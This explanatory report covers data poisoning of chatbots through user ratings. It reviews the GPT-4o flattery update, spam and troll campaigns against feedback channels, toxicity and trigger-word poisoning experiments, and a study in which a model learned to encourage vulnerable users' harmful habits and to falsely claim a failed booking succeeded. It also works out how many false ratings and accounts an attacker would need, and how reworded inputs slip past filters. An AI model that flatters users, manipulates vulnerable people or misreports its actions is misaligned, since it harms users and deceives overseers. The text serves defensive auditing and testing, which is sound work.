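On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

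A small shared preference among honest users can have the same effect as a very large attack. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. To create the same majority among users who are evenly split, an attacker would have to add $a$ false ratings to $n$ honest ones so that

$$\frac{0.5n + a}{n + a} = 0.55 \;\Longrightarrow\; a = \frac{n}{9}$$

For the large service with 10 million honest ratings, that is about 1.1 million false ratings, or nearly 56,000 accounts at 20 ratings each. The 55% is invented, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real one or the weight it gave to thumbs. But the calculation shows why the incident is poor evidence that an attacker could afford to change a chatbot's general style. OpenAI's descriptions of the incident mention no attacker, and honest users can supply a preference like this without anyone organising them.

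The incident also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. Meta's comparison of chatbots with different weights on hearts is cleaner evidence that honest ratings can change a model's behavior.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model did well on its standard tests, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Users in a small live trial also seemed to like the model, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and choices between two answers, so a preference that distorts training can distort the trial too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

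By Sunday 27 April, two days after OpenAI completed the release, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A narrow attack would be much harder to notice. Suppose Harbour's company tries a new model on 1% of its traffic for a week, and the model repeats the false claim in 30% of its answers about water filters. If one answer in 5,000 is about water filters, the trial would include about 23 false answers. If users rate 0.5% of answers, they would rate at least one of those 23 in about one trial in nine.

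Restoring an old model also leaves the ratings in place. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. After an attack, a company would also have to find and delete the false ratings, or the next training round could bring the effect back.

### Spammers who reported their mail as good

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

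A spammer has more control than a chatbot user because they can write the message as well as label it. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts took part, whether the filter changed, or whether Google had to reverse anything. His description shows that organised groups will attack a feedback channel repeatedly when they can profit from it, but not that they succeed. They may have kept trying because some attempts worked, or only because trying took little effort.

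He also describes a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its position in Google's and Apple's app stores. At the large service, a few thousand ratings would be enough to place 250 in the training set but far too few to reach a 0.5% share. But app stores can use ratings directly in a ranking, whereas a chatbot company has to train on them before they have any effect.

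Bursztein recommends protecting a filter by preventing a small group of users from supplying a large part of its training data. A company can cap each user's contribution or give less weight to each additional rating from the same user. If an account's first rating counts fully, its second counts a half, its third a third and so on, 50 ratings have a total weight of about 4.5. The 10,000 false ratings from Harbour's 200 accounts would then have about the same weight as 900 users giving one rating each. Most honest users submit too few ratings for this to reduce their influence much.

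He also suggests a fixed set of test cases that every new version must pass before release. This can reveal a broad attack, but it will miss a false claim about water filters unless the set includes a question about them.

### Trolls among BlenderBot's users

Meta tested whether looking at a user's whole record helps to find bad data, using messages that members of the public wrote to BlenderBot 3 (Ju, Xu and colleagues, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic or made no sense. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

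That 13% isn't a poisoned share, because it counts rude messages, not false ratings. The study also doesn't show that these users changed BlenderBot.

To measure how much damage trolls could do, Ju and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. Each run used only about 200 labelled messages, about ten from each simulated user. Trolls supplied half of the data and, in the main test, gave the wrong label 80% of the time. About 40% of the labels were therefore false, a far larger share than in any attack on Harbour considered so far.

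The filters compared each user's label with the prediction of a model trained on other data. One removed individual labels that disagreed with the prediction. Another also removed everything from users whose labels disagreed too often. The table shows the classifier's error rate after training. With no trolls and no filter, the rate was 4%.

| Filter | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who submit only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe |
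|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Individual labels | 19% | 31% |
| Users and individual labels | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the filter that considered users as well as labels worked best, although 46% of what it removed was not troll data. Against the subtler trolls, both filters made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages.

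Harbour's attacker is more like the subtler trolls, because the false ratings all support the same claim and concern a topic that few honest users rate. This is another reason to start with $f = 1$ for such an attack.

In a test on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations, judging each message partly by the same user's other messages also identified trolls better than judging it alone. A chatbot company would often have less data on each user, since the average ChatGPT user probably gives at most two ratings a quarter.

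### Tay and chatbots that copy their users

Tay was an experimental Microsoft chatbot that talked with strangers on social networks such as Twitter. According to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, by Vanian (2016), Tay was meant to learn more about language as more people chatted with it. Microsoft launched it in March 2016 and apologised for its offensive tweets two days later.

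Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack that some of Tay's users carried out within 24 hours of its launch. PCWorld reported that Lee didn't explain exactly how the attack worked, but that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had both repeated and learned their phrases.

The Tay incident doesn't help estimate how many false ratings an attack would need. Tay's users controlled their own messages, and nothing in these accounts of the incident suggests that they used ratings. If Tay only echoed the messages, one person could get it to post an offensive tweet with one message, and no training was involved. If Tay also learned the phrases, the attackers had supplied the text themselves, which someone who rates a chatbot's answers can't do. The incident was easy to notice because Tay's answers were public, and Microsoft ended it by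 quickly taking Tay off Twitter.

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) simulated the kind of training that Tay was supposed to use. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, they trained two small chatbots, their own DD-BART and an early version of Meta's BlenderBot, to imitate the users' side of conversations. Other chatbots played the honest users, and automated attackers wrote toxic messages in some of the conversations.

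Each training run used 60,000 examples, each made up of a user's message and the turns before it. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers under the most successful attack in each case. The last two columns show attacks that planted a trigger word.

| Poisoned conversations | DD-BART, ordinary prompts | BlenderBot, ordinary prompts | DD-BART, toxic prompts | BlenderBot, toxic prompts | DD-BART, trigger | BlenderBot, trigger |
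|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% | – | – |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 14% | 5% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 38% | 32% | 75% | 71% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% | 61% | 43% | 90% | 99.5% |

Even an attacker who wrote the training text had to poison far more than 1% of the conversations to make the chatbots toxic in ordinary use. This fits the earlier conclusion that changing a chatbot's general style takes a large share of the whole training set.

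On toxic prompts, 1% was enough for a clear effect. The simulated honest conversations began with harmless messages, so they probably contained few polite replies to abuse, which could have counteracted the attacker's examples.

The trigger attack also had little opposition, but it still needed many examples. At 1%, training included about 240 toxic messages linked to the trigger, and DD-BART almost never responded to it. At 10%, there were about 2,400, and the trigger worked three times out of four. So the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues are not a universal threshold. With BlenderBot, the trigger worked well only when the toxic messages were repetitive. When they were more varied, the trigger produced toxic answers at most 6.5% of the time at these rates.

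Removing toxic examples before training and blocking toxic answers afterwards greatly reduced the effect of the 30% attack. On toxic prompts, 5% of DD-BART's answers and 1% of BlenderBot's were still toxic. When the attackers reworded their messages to get past such filters, the figures rose to 18% and 14%. A company that measures $f$ only with attackers who don't try to evade its filters will therefore overestimate its protection.

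### How selecting extreme ratings magnifies a minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a minority of users who could change a chatbot without meaning to. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked with simulated users about problems such as drinking and gambling. A few of these users were easily influenced and gave the chatbot high scores when it encouraged their harmful habits. The others responded better to good advice.

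Another language model scored the conversations from the users' point of view. Williams and colleagues labelled the highest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them with KTO. They repeated this with new conversations until the average score stopped rising.

Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving other users appropriate advice.

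Selecting the extremes can give such a minority much more influence. If the minority accounts for a fraction $v$ of all conversations and the developer selects the highest-scoring fraction $e$ as thumbs-up examples, the minority's share of those examples can be as high as $v/e$ (or 1, if $v$ is larger than $e$). For example, in a round of 4,000 conversations with $v = 0.02$ and $e = 1/16$, 80 conversations would come from the minority and the developer would select 250. If all 80 were selected, they would make up 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

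The minority's share of the examples would usually be smaller, because some of its conversations would score too low to be selected. If a minority conversation is $r$ times as likely as another to be selected, its share is

$$\frac{rv}{rv + 1 - v}$$

With $r = 5$, the minority supplies about 9% of the thumbs-up examples. This calculation uses the earlier formula for the poisoned share, with $r$ in place of $f$, so an auditor can treat selection as a filter that passes some ratings more often than others.

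The effect can also build up over several rounds. At first the chatbot seldom encourages harmful habits, so the minority has little to reward. When a slightly more encouraging answer appears, it gets a high score and enters the training data. The next version gives such answers more often, and more of the minority's conversations reach the top sixteenth.

A similar selection could greatly strengthen the attack on Harbour. The company sampled one rating in 14 at random, so only 250 of the 3,500 false ratings that survived the filters entered the training set, making up 0.25% of it. Suppose users instead gave scores out of ten and the company kept only the highest-scoring fourteenth. If all 3,500 false ratings were tens and were selected, they would make up about 3.5% of the training set. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have only two values, so the company couldn't rank them this way unless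 it combined them with another score.

In their summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the absolute number of conversations with easily influenced users probably matters more than their share. Harmful behaviour towards these users hardly depended on their share of the population. But in a round of fixed size, a smaller share also means fewer conversations with them, so this result doesn't show which of the two matters more. Training repeatedly until the score stopped rising could also have hidden differences in how quickly the behaviour appeared.

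Unrelated honest data gave little protection. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from public safety datasets, and the chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour even when these made up 75% of the training data. When 2% of the users were easily influenced, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, probably because the test questions don't contain the cues that identify such users.

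Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations worked only partly. In the conversations about harmful habits, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful answers, but the chatbot learned from the mildly encouraging ones that passed and later gave more harmful answers. In another test, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Setting $f$ from the number of bad examples a filter removes can therefore overstate how well the filter protects the finished model.

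No real users took part, and the simulation made the minority's scores more consistent than real people's would probably be. Williams and colleagues also didn't test a deliberate attack, though they think users could in principle train a chatbot to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. Their results are a warning about how a company selects ratings, but they don't show how many false ratings an attacker needs.

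### Why a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a chatbot's ratings. GPT-4o had no known attacker, the spammers targeted an email filter, and Tay's users attacked it with messages. Even if no company ever reported an attack on ratings, someone could still have tried one.

The public learns of an attack only if the company notices the change, traces it to false ratings and decides to publish. If companies noticed 30% of attacks, traced 30% of those and published 30% of the ones they traced, the public would hear of 2.7% of attacks, and there would be a 76% chance of no report after ten attacks. These rates are invented, but each step is hard. Chatbots make false claims for many reasons, a false thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one, and a company that has removed the link between ratings and accounts may be unable to show that the ratings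 came from one group. Companies also have reasons not to publish, since the details can embarrass them and help other attackers.

A lack of reports is better evidence against successful attacks on a chatbot's general style, because a company would probably notice a change in style as quickly as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

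## Testing the estimate on a copy of the training pipeline

A company that runs a chatbot can test the estimate itself instead of relying on percentages from other people's experiments. It can copy its own rating set, add false ratings about a harmless invented fact, train an unreleased model on the copy, and measure how often the model repeats the fact. Because the company wrote the false ratings, it knows exactly how many there are, which it would never know in a real attack.

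Some developers already do something similar in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, says the developers added 50 harmless conversations to the training text, twice each, in which the assistant switches to German after a trigger. They wanted to learn whether this behavior would survive later stages of training.

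### Choosing the fact and the training runs

The planted fact should match the goal in the threat model. Harbour's attacker wants to spread a claim about a water filter, so Harbour's company could plant the claim that household water filters first went on sale in Oslo. The claim is harmless and easy to count, and honest users rate answers on this topic. A claim about an invented animal would have no honest ratings to oppose it.

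The training runs could follow the design that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used in *Hubble*, although they studied how models memorise pretraining text. They trained models of two sizes on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted texts, and randomly assigned each planted text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the planted texts, to make the counts exact.

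When the number of copies was the same, the models trained on five times as much text memorised nearly every kind of planted text less well. This favours the share rule, unlike Souly and colleagues' results. A company can't know in advance which result its training will resemble, so it should vary the number of planted ratings and the number of honest ratings separately.

The test should also vary the number of honest ratings on the attacked topic separately from the number on other topics. If the attacked topic has too few, staff can add more by asking plain questions about it and rating the answers as honest users would, with about as many mistakes as real users make.

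### Keeping the rest of the pipeline unchanged

Planted ratings should enter the copied pipeline at the same point where users' ratings enter the real one. The production model writes the answers being rated, each rating carries a test account's ID, and the company's normal filters and sampling then apply.

The filters can greatly change the result. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO pairs built from answers that an AI judge had scored from 1 to 10. For most of the data, the developers kept a pair only if the better answer scored above 6, the scores differed by at least 2, and neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A company that applied such rules to users' choices would probably discard many pairs in which a false sentence and a true one read equally well. A test that added planted pairs after this step would overstate the attack's effect.

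The test should also keep the other reward signals. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning scored by fixed rules takes in no outside preference labels, so false ratings can't enter at that stage. A copy that left out such a stage could give the false ratings more influence than they would have in production.

Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained OLMo 2, an open model, after removing randomly chosen pairs from its DPO data. The model's rate of harmful answers on their test was 7.6% with all the data, 8.2% without 12,000 pairs and 6.7% without 30,000. The margins of error, about half a point, covered only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.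 A difference of one or two points from a single run could therefore be chance. Five seeds seems a reasonable minimum for each condition, including the one with no planted ratings.

A run in which staff write the false answers themselves is also worth including. When Hillel and colleagues did this, the planted claims appeared in 93% of open-ended answers. If this run shows no effect, the test probably has a fault, and reassuring results from the other runs mean little.

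Planting several facts in one training run saves money. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments during the pretraining of a single model by changing 1.8% of its training text. It found no sign that the experiments affected one another, but warns that they could if they change much of the data or target similar behaviours. A company should therefore choose facts on unrelated topics and keep the total number of planted ratings small.

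### What to measure

The main measure should be how often the claim appears in answers to plain, open-ended questions, because multiple-choice tests greatly overstated the effect in *LLM Hypnosis*. The test's format can mislead in other ways. When Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice questions and tested the model on fill-in-the-blank versions, planting more copies lowered its accuracy.

Direct questions can also miss a claim that affects other answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents supporting false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then asked the models for code for a smart oven, safety advice to bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The false facts carried over to tasks like these unless they were obviously absurd. Harbour's company could ask for a timeline of household inventions.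 It should also ask about other appliances, to see whether the model now places their origins in Oslo too.

Models drop some planted claims when a user argues. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained to accept facts supplied in a prompt abandoned them when challenged over several turns. A company should record such cases separately rather than as failed attacks, because most users who read a false claim about a water filter won't argue with it.

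Fendley and colleagues recommend allowing for several measures of general ability, since one score may miss how a poisoned model differs from a clean one.

The company should then train the model on the next quarter's ratings, without planting any, and repeat the questions. Published results differ on how long planted effects last. Wei and colleagues found that a model no longer retained texts planted only in the first quarter of its pretraining. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a small model learned a planted behaviour from poisoned reasoning examples, and the attack success rate fell but stayed above 50% after DPO on 10,000 maths samples.

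### Measuring how many false ratings pass the filters

The test also replaces the guess for $f$ with a measurement:

$$\hat f = \frac{\text{planted ratings kept} \,/\, \text{planted ratings submitted}}{\text{honest ratings kept} \,/\, \text{honest ratings submitted}}$$

The hat in $\hat f$ marks an estimate. Suppose Harbour's company submits 12,000 planted ratings from 240 test accounts, and the filters keep 4,200 of them, or 35%. If the filters keep 70% of the honest ratings, $\hat f$ is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5.

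If the filters keep or remove each rating separately, the 95% range for $f$ is about 0.49 to 0.51. If they keep or remove whole accounts, the sample is effectively 240 accounts, and the range widens to about 0.41 to 0.59.

Catching every planted rating doesn't prove that $f$ is zero. A filter that lets through 1% of false ratings would still catch all 300 planted ratings about 5% of the time.

This part of the test requires no training, so the company can easily repeat it whenever it changes a filter. People who didn't design the filters should write the planted ratings, because the designers would tend to write ratings they already expect the filters to catch.

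### From test results to a revised budget

The table gives invented results for Harbour. The company drew the planted ratings for each run from the 4,200 that had passed its filters.

| Planted ratings in training | Honest ratings in training | Honest ratings on water filters | Answers with the claim, average | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20 | 1% | 0–2% |
| 250 | 100,000 | 20 | 3% | 1–6% |
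| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 12% | 7–19% |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 33% | 26–41% |
| 4,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 35% | 27–42% |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 14% | 9–20% |

Halving the total number of honest ratings made almost no difference, so the count rule fits this attack. But raising the number of honest ratings on water filters from 20 to 2,000 cut the effect by more than half, so the result applies only to topics that few people rate.

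The attacker wants the claim in 30% of answers. A straight line between the averages for 1,000 and 4,000 planted ratings reaches 30% at about 3,600. With $s = 0.05$ and $f = 0.5$, the attacker would have to submit

$$a = \frac{3{,}600}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 144{,}000$$

ratings, from 2,880 accounts at 50 ratings each. The estimate from published experiments was 200,000 ratings for only about half of this effect, so in this example the borrowed figure made Harbour look safer than it was.

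The company should plan its defences around the seeds that favoured the attacker. The top of each range reaches 30% at about 2,500 planted ratings. With $f$ at 0.59, the attacker's budget falls to about 85,000 ratings and 1,700 accounts.

The filters might treat a surge of either size differently from the 12,000 ratings in the test, so the company should repeat the filter measurement at the larger size before relying on these budgets.

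### Tracing a behaviour to particular ratings

If a chatbot starts repeating a strange claim, its company will want to know which ratings caused it. Data attribution methods estimate this by scoring each training example for its contribution to a behaviour. One such method, the influence function, gives a rating $d$ the score

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that rating, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted ratings, $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves. A positive score means giving $d$ more weight in training would make the model fit the trusted ratings worse.

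Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested a faster approximation on reward models based on Llama-3-8B. They flipped labels in sets of 15,000 comparisons so that 6.6% wrongly favoured long answers in one set and 4.2% wrongly favoured flattering answers in another. A random flipped label scored higher than a random unflipped one 80% of the time in the length set and 71% in the flattery set, where guessing would give 50%. In the original data, people judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

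Preparing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. As few as 50 trusted ratings were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted ratings from a different dataset, the method's accuracy fell to 62%.

This accuracy is too low to pick out a small attack without further checks. Suppose a method caught 80% of the 250 false ratings in Harbour's training set but also flagged a third of the 100,000 honest ones. Only 200 of the more than 33,000 flagged ratings, or about 0.6%, would be false. The company would have to narrow the list by topic or account before anyone could read it.

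Xiao and Aranguri studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. After DPO, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an innocent formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Their method measures how the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, change from a refusal to a harmful answer. It then ranks the training pairs by how closely the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one matches that change.

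The ranking was tested by removing its top pairs from the 378,341 in the dataset, retraining the model and measuring its rate of harmful answers, which had been 7.6% before the removal. The same test was run on rankings from a gradient-based method related to influence functions and from a language model that judged how toxic each answer was.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
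|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Language model as judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random choice | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

The activation method used the least compute and worked best with 30,000 pairs removed. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, instead of removing them, lowered the rate further, to 1.7%. The methods that used more compute did better with only 3,000 pairs removed, which is closer to the size of an attack through ratings. The study covers one family of models, one behaviour and DPO, so a company that trains with KTO or a reward model would have to test the method for itself.

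Researchers often check attribution methods by retraining the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares its predictions with the results of 100 retraining runs of GPT-2, each on half of the training data. Few companies could afford that for a chatbot. A cheaper check is to count how many planted ratings the method ranks near the top. If a training set holds 250 planted ratings and 100,000 honest ones, a random list of 1,000 would contain two or three planted ones on average. A method that puts 100 of them in its top 1,000 finds about 40 times as many as chance would.

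### How such a test can mislead

A company may save money by testing on a smaller model than the one it releases, but this can make an attack look weaker than it is. In *Hubble*, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised planted texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that planted changes generally had more effect on the larger ones. *PoisonBench* found no consistent trend with model size for preference tuning, so a company can't simply correct for size. It should test at least two sizes and repeat the most important condition on the full model.

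The choice of planted fact can inflate or hide an effect. Slocum and colleagues found that a model often favoured the false version of some recent events before they had trained it on anything false, because the true events were surprising. Without a control, they could have mistaken this for a successful attack. A planted fact that contradicts basic science can hide an effect, because models drop it more easily under questioning than they would a plausible claim. The planted fact should be about as believable as the claim in the threat model, and the company should report the difference from the control along with the raw percentage.

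Unanswered questions can distort the percentage too. In Slocum and colleagues' open-ended test, the original model declined to answer about half the questions on those recent events, and the trained model declined about a fifth. The researchers scored only the answers. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions and makes the false claim in 25 of those answers, its rate is 50% by that method, but it misleads only 25% of the people who ask. An auditor estimating harm to users should divide by all the questions.

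Good benchmark scores don't show that an attack failed. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model scored 55.15% on general questions, against 55.51% for the same model without the ten experiments, yet one of the experiments had planted a backdoor that leaked users' prompts. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, DPO on poisoned data still improved the models' scores on the benchmark the developer would check. Standard safety tests also miss the behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri found in OLMo 2, because the harmful requests in those tests lack the formatting instruction that triggers it.
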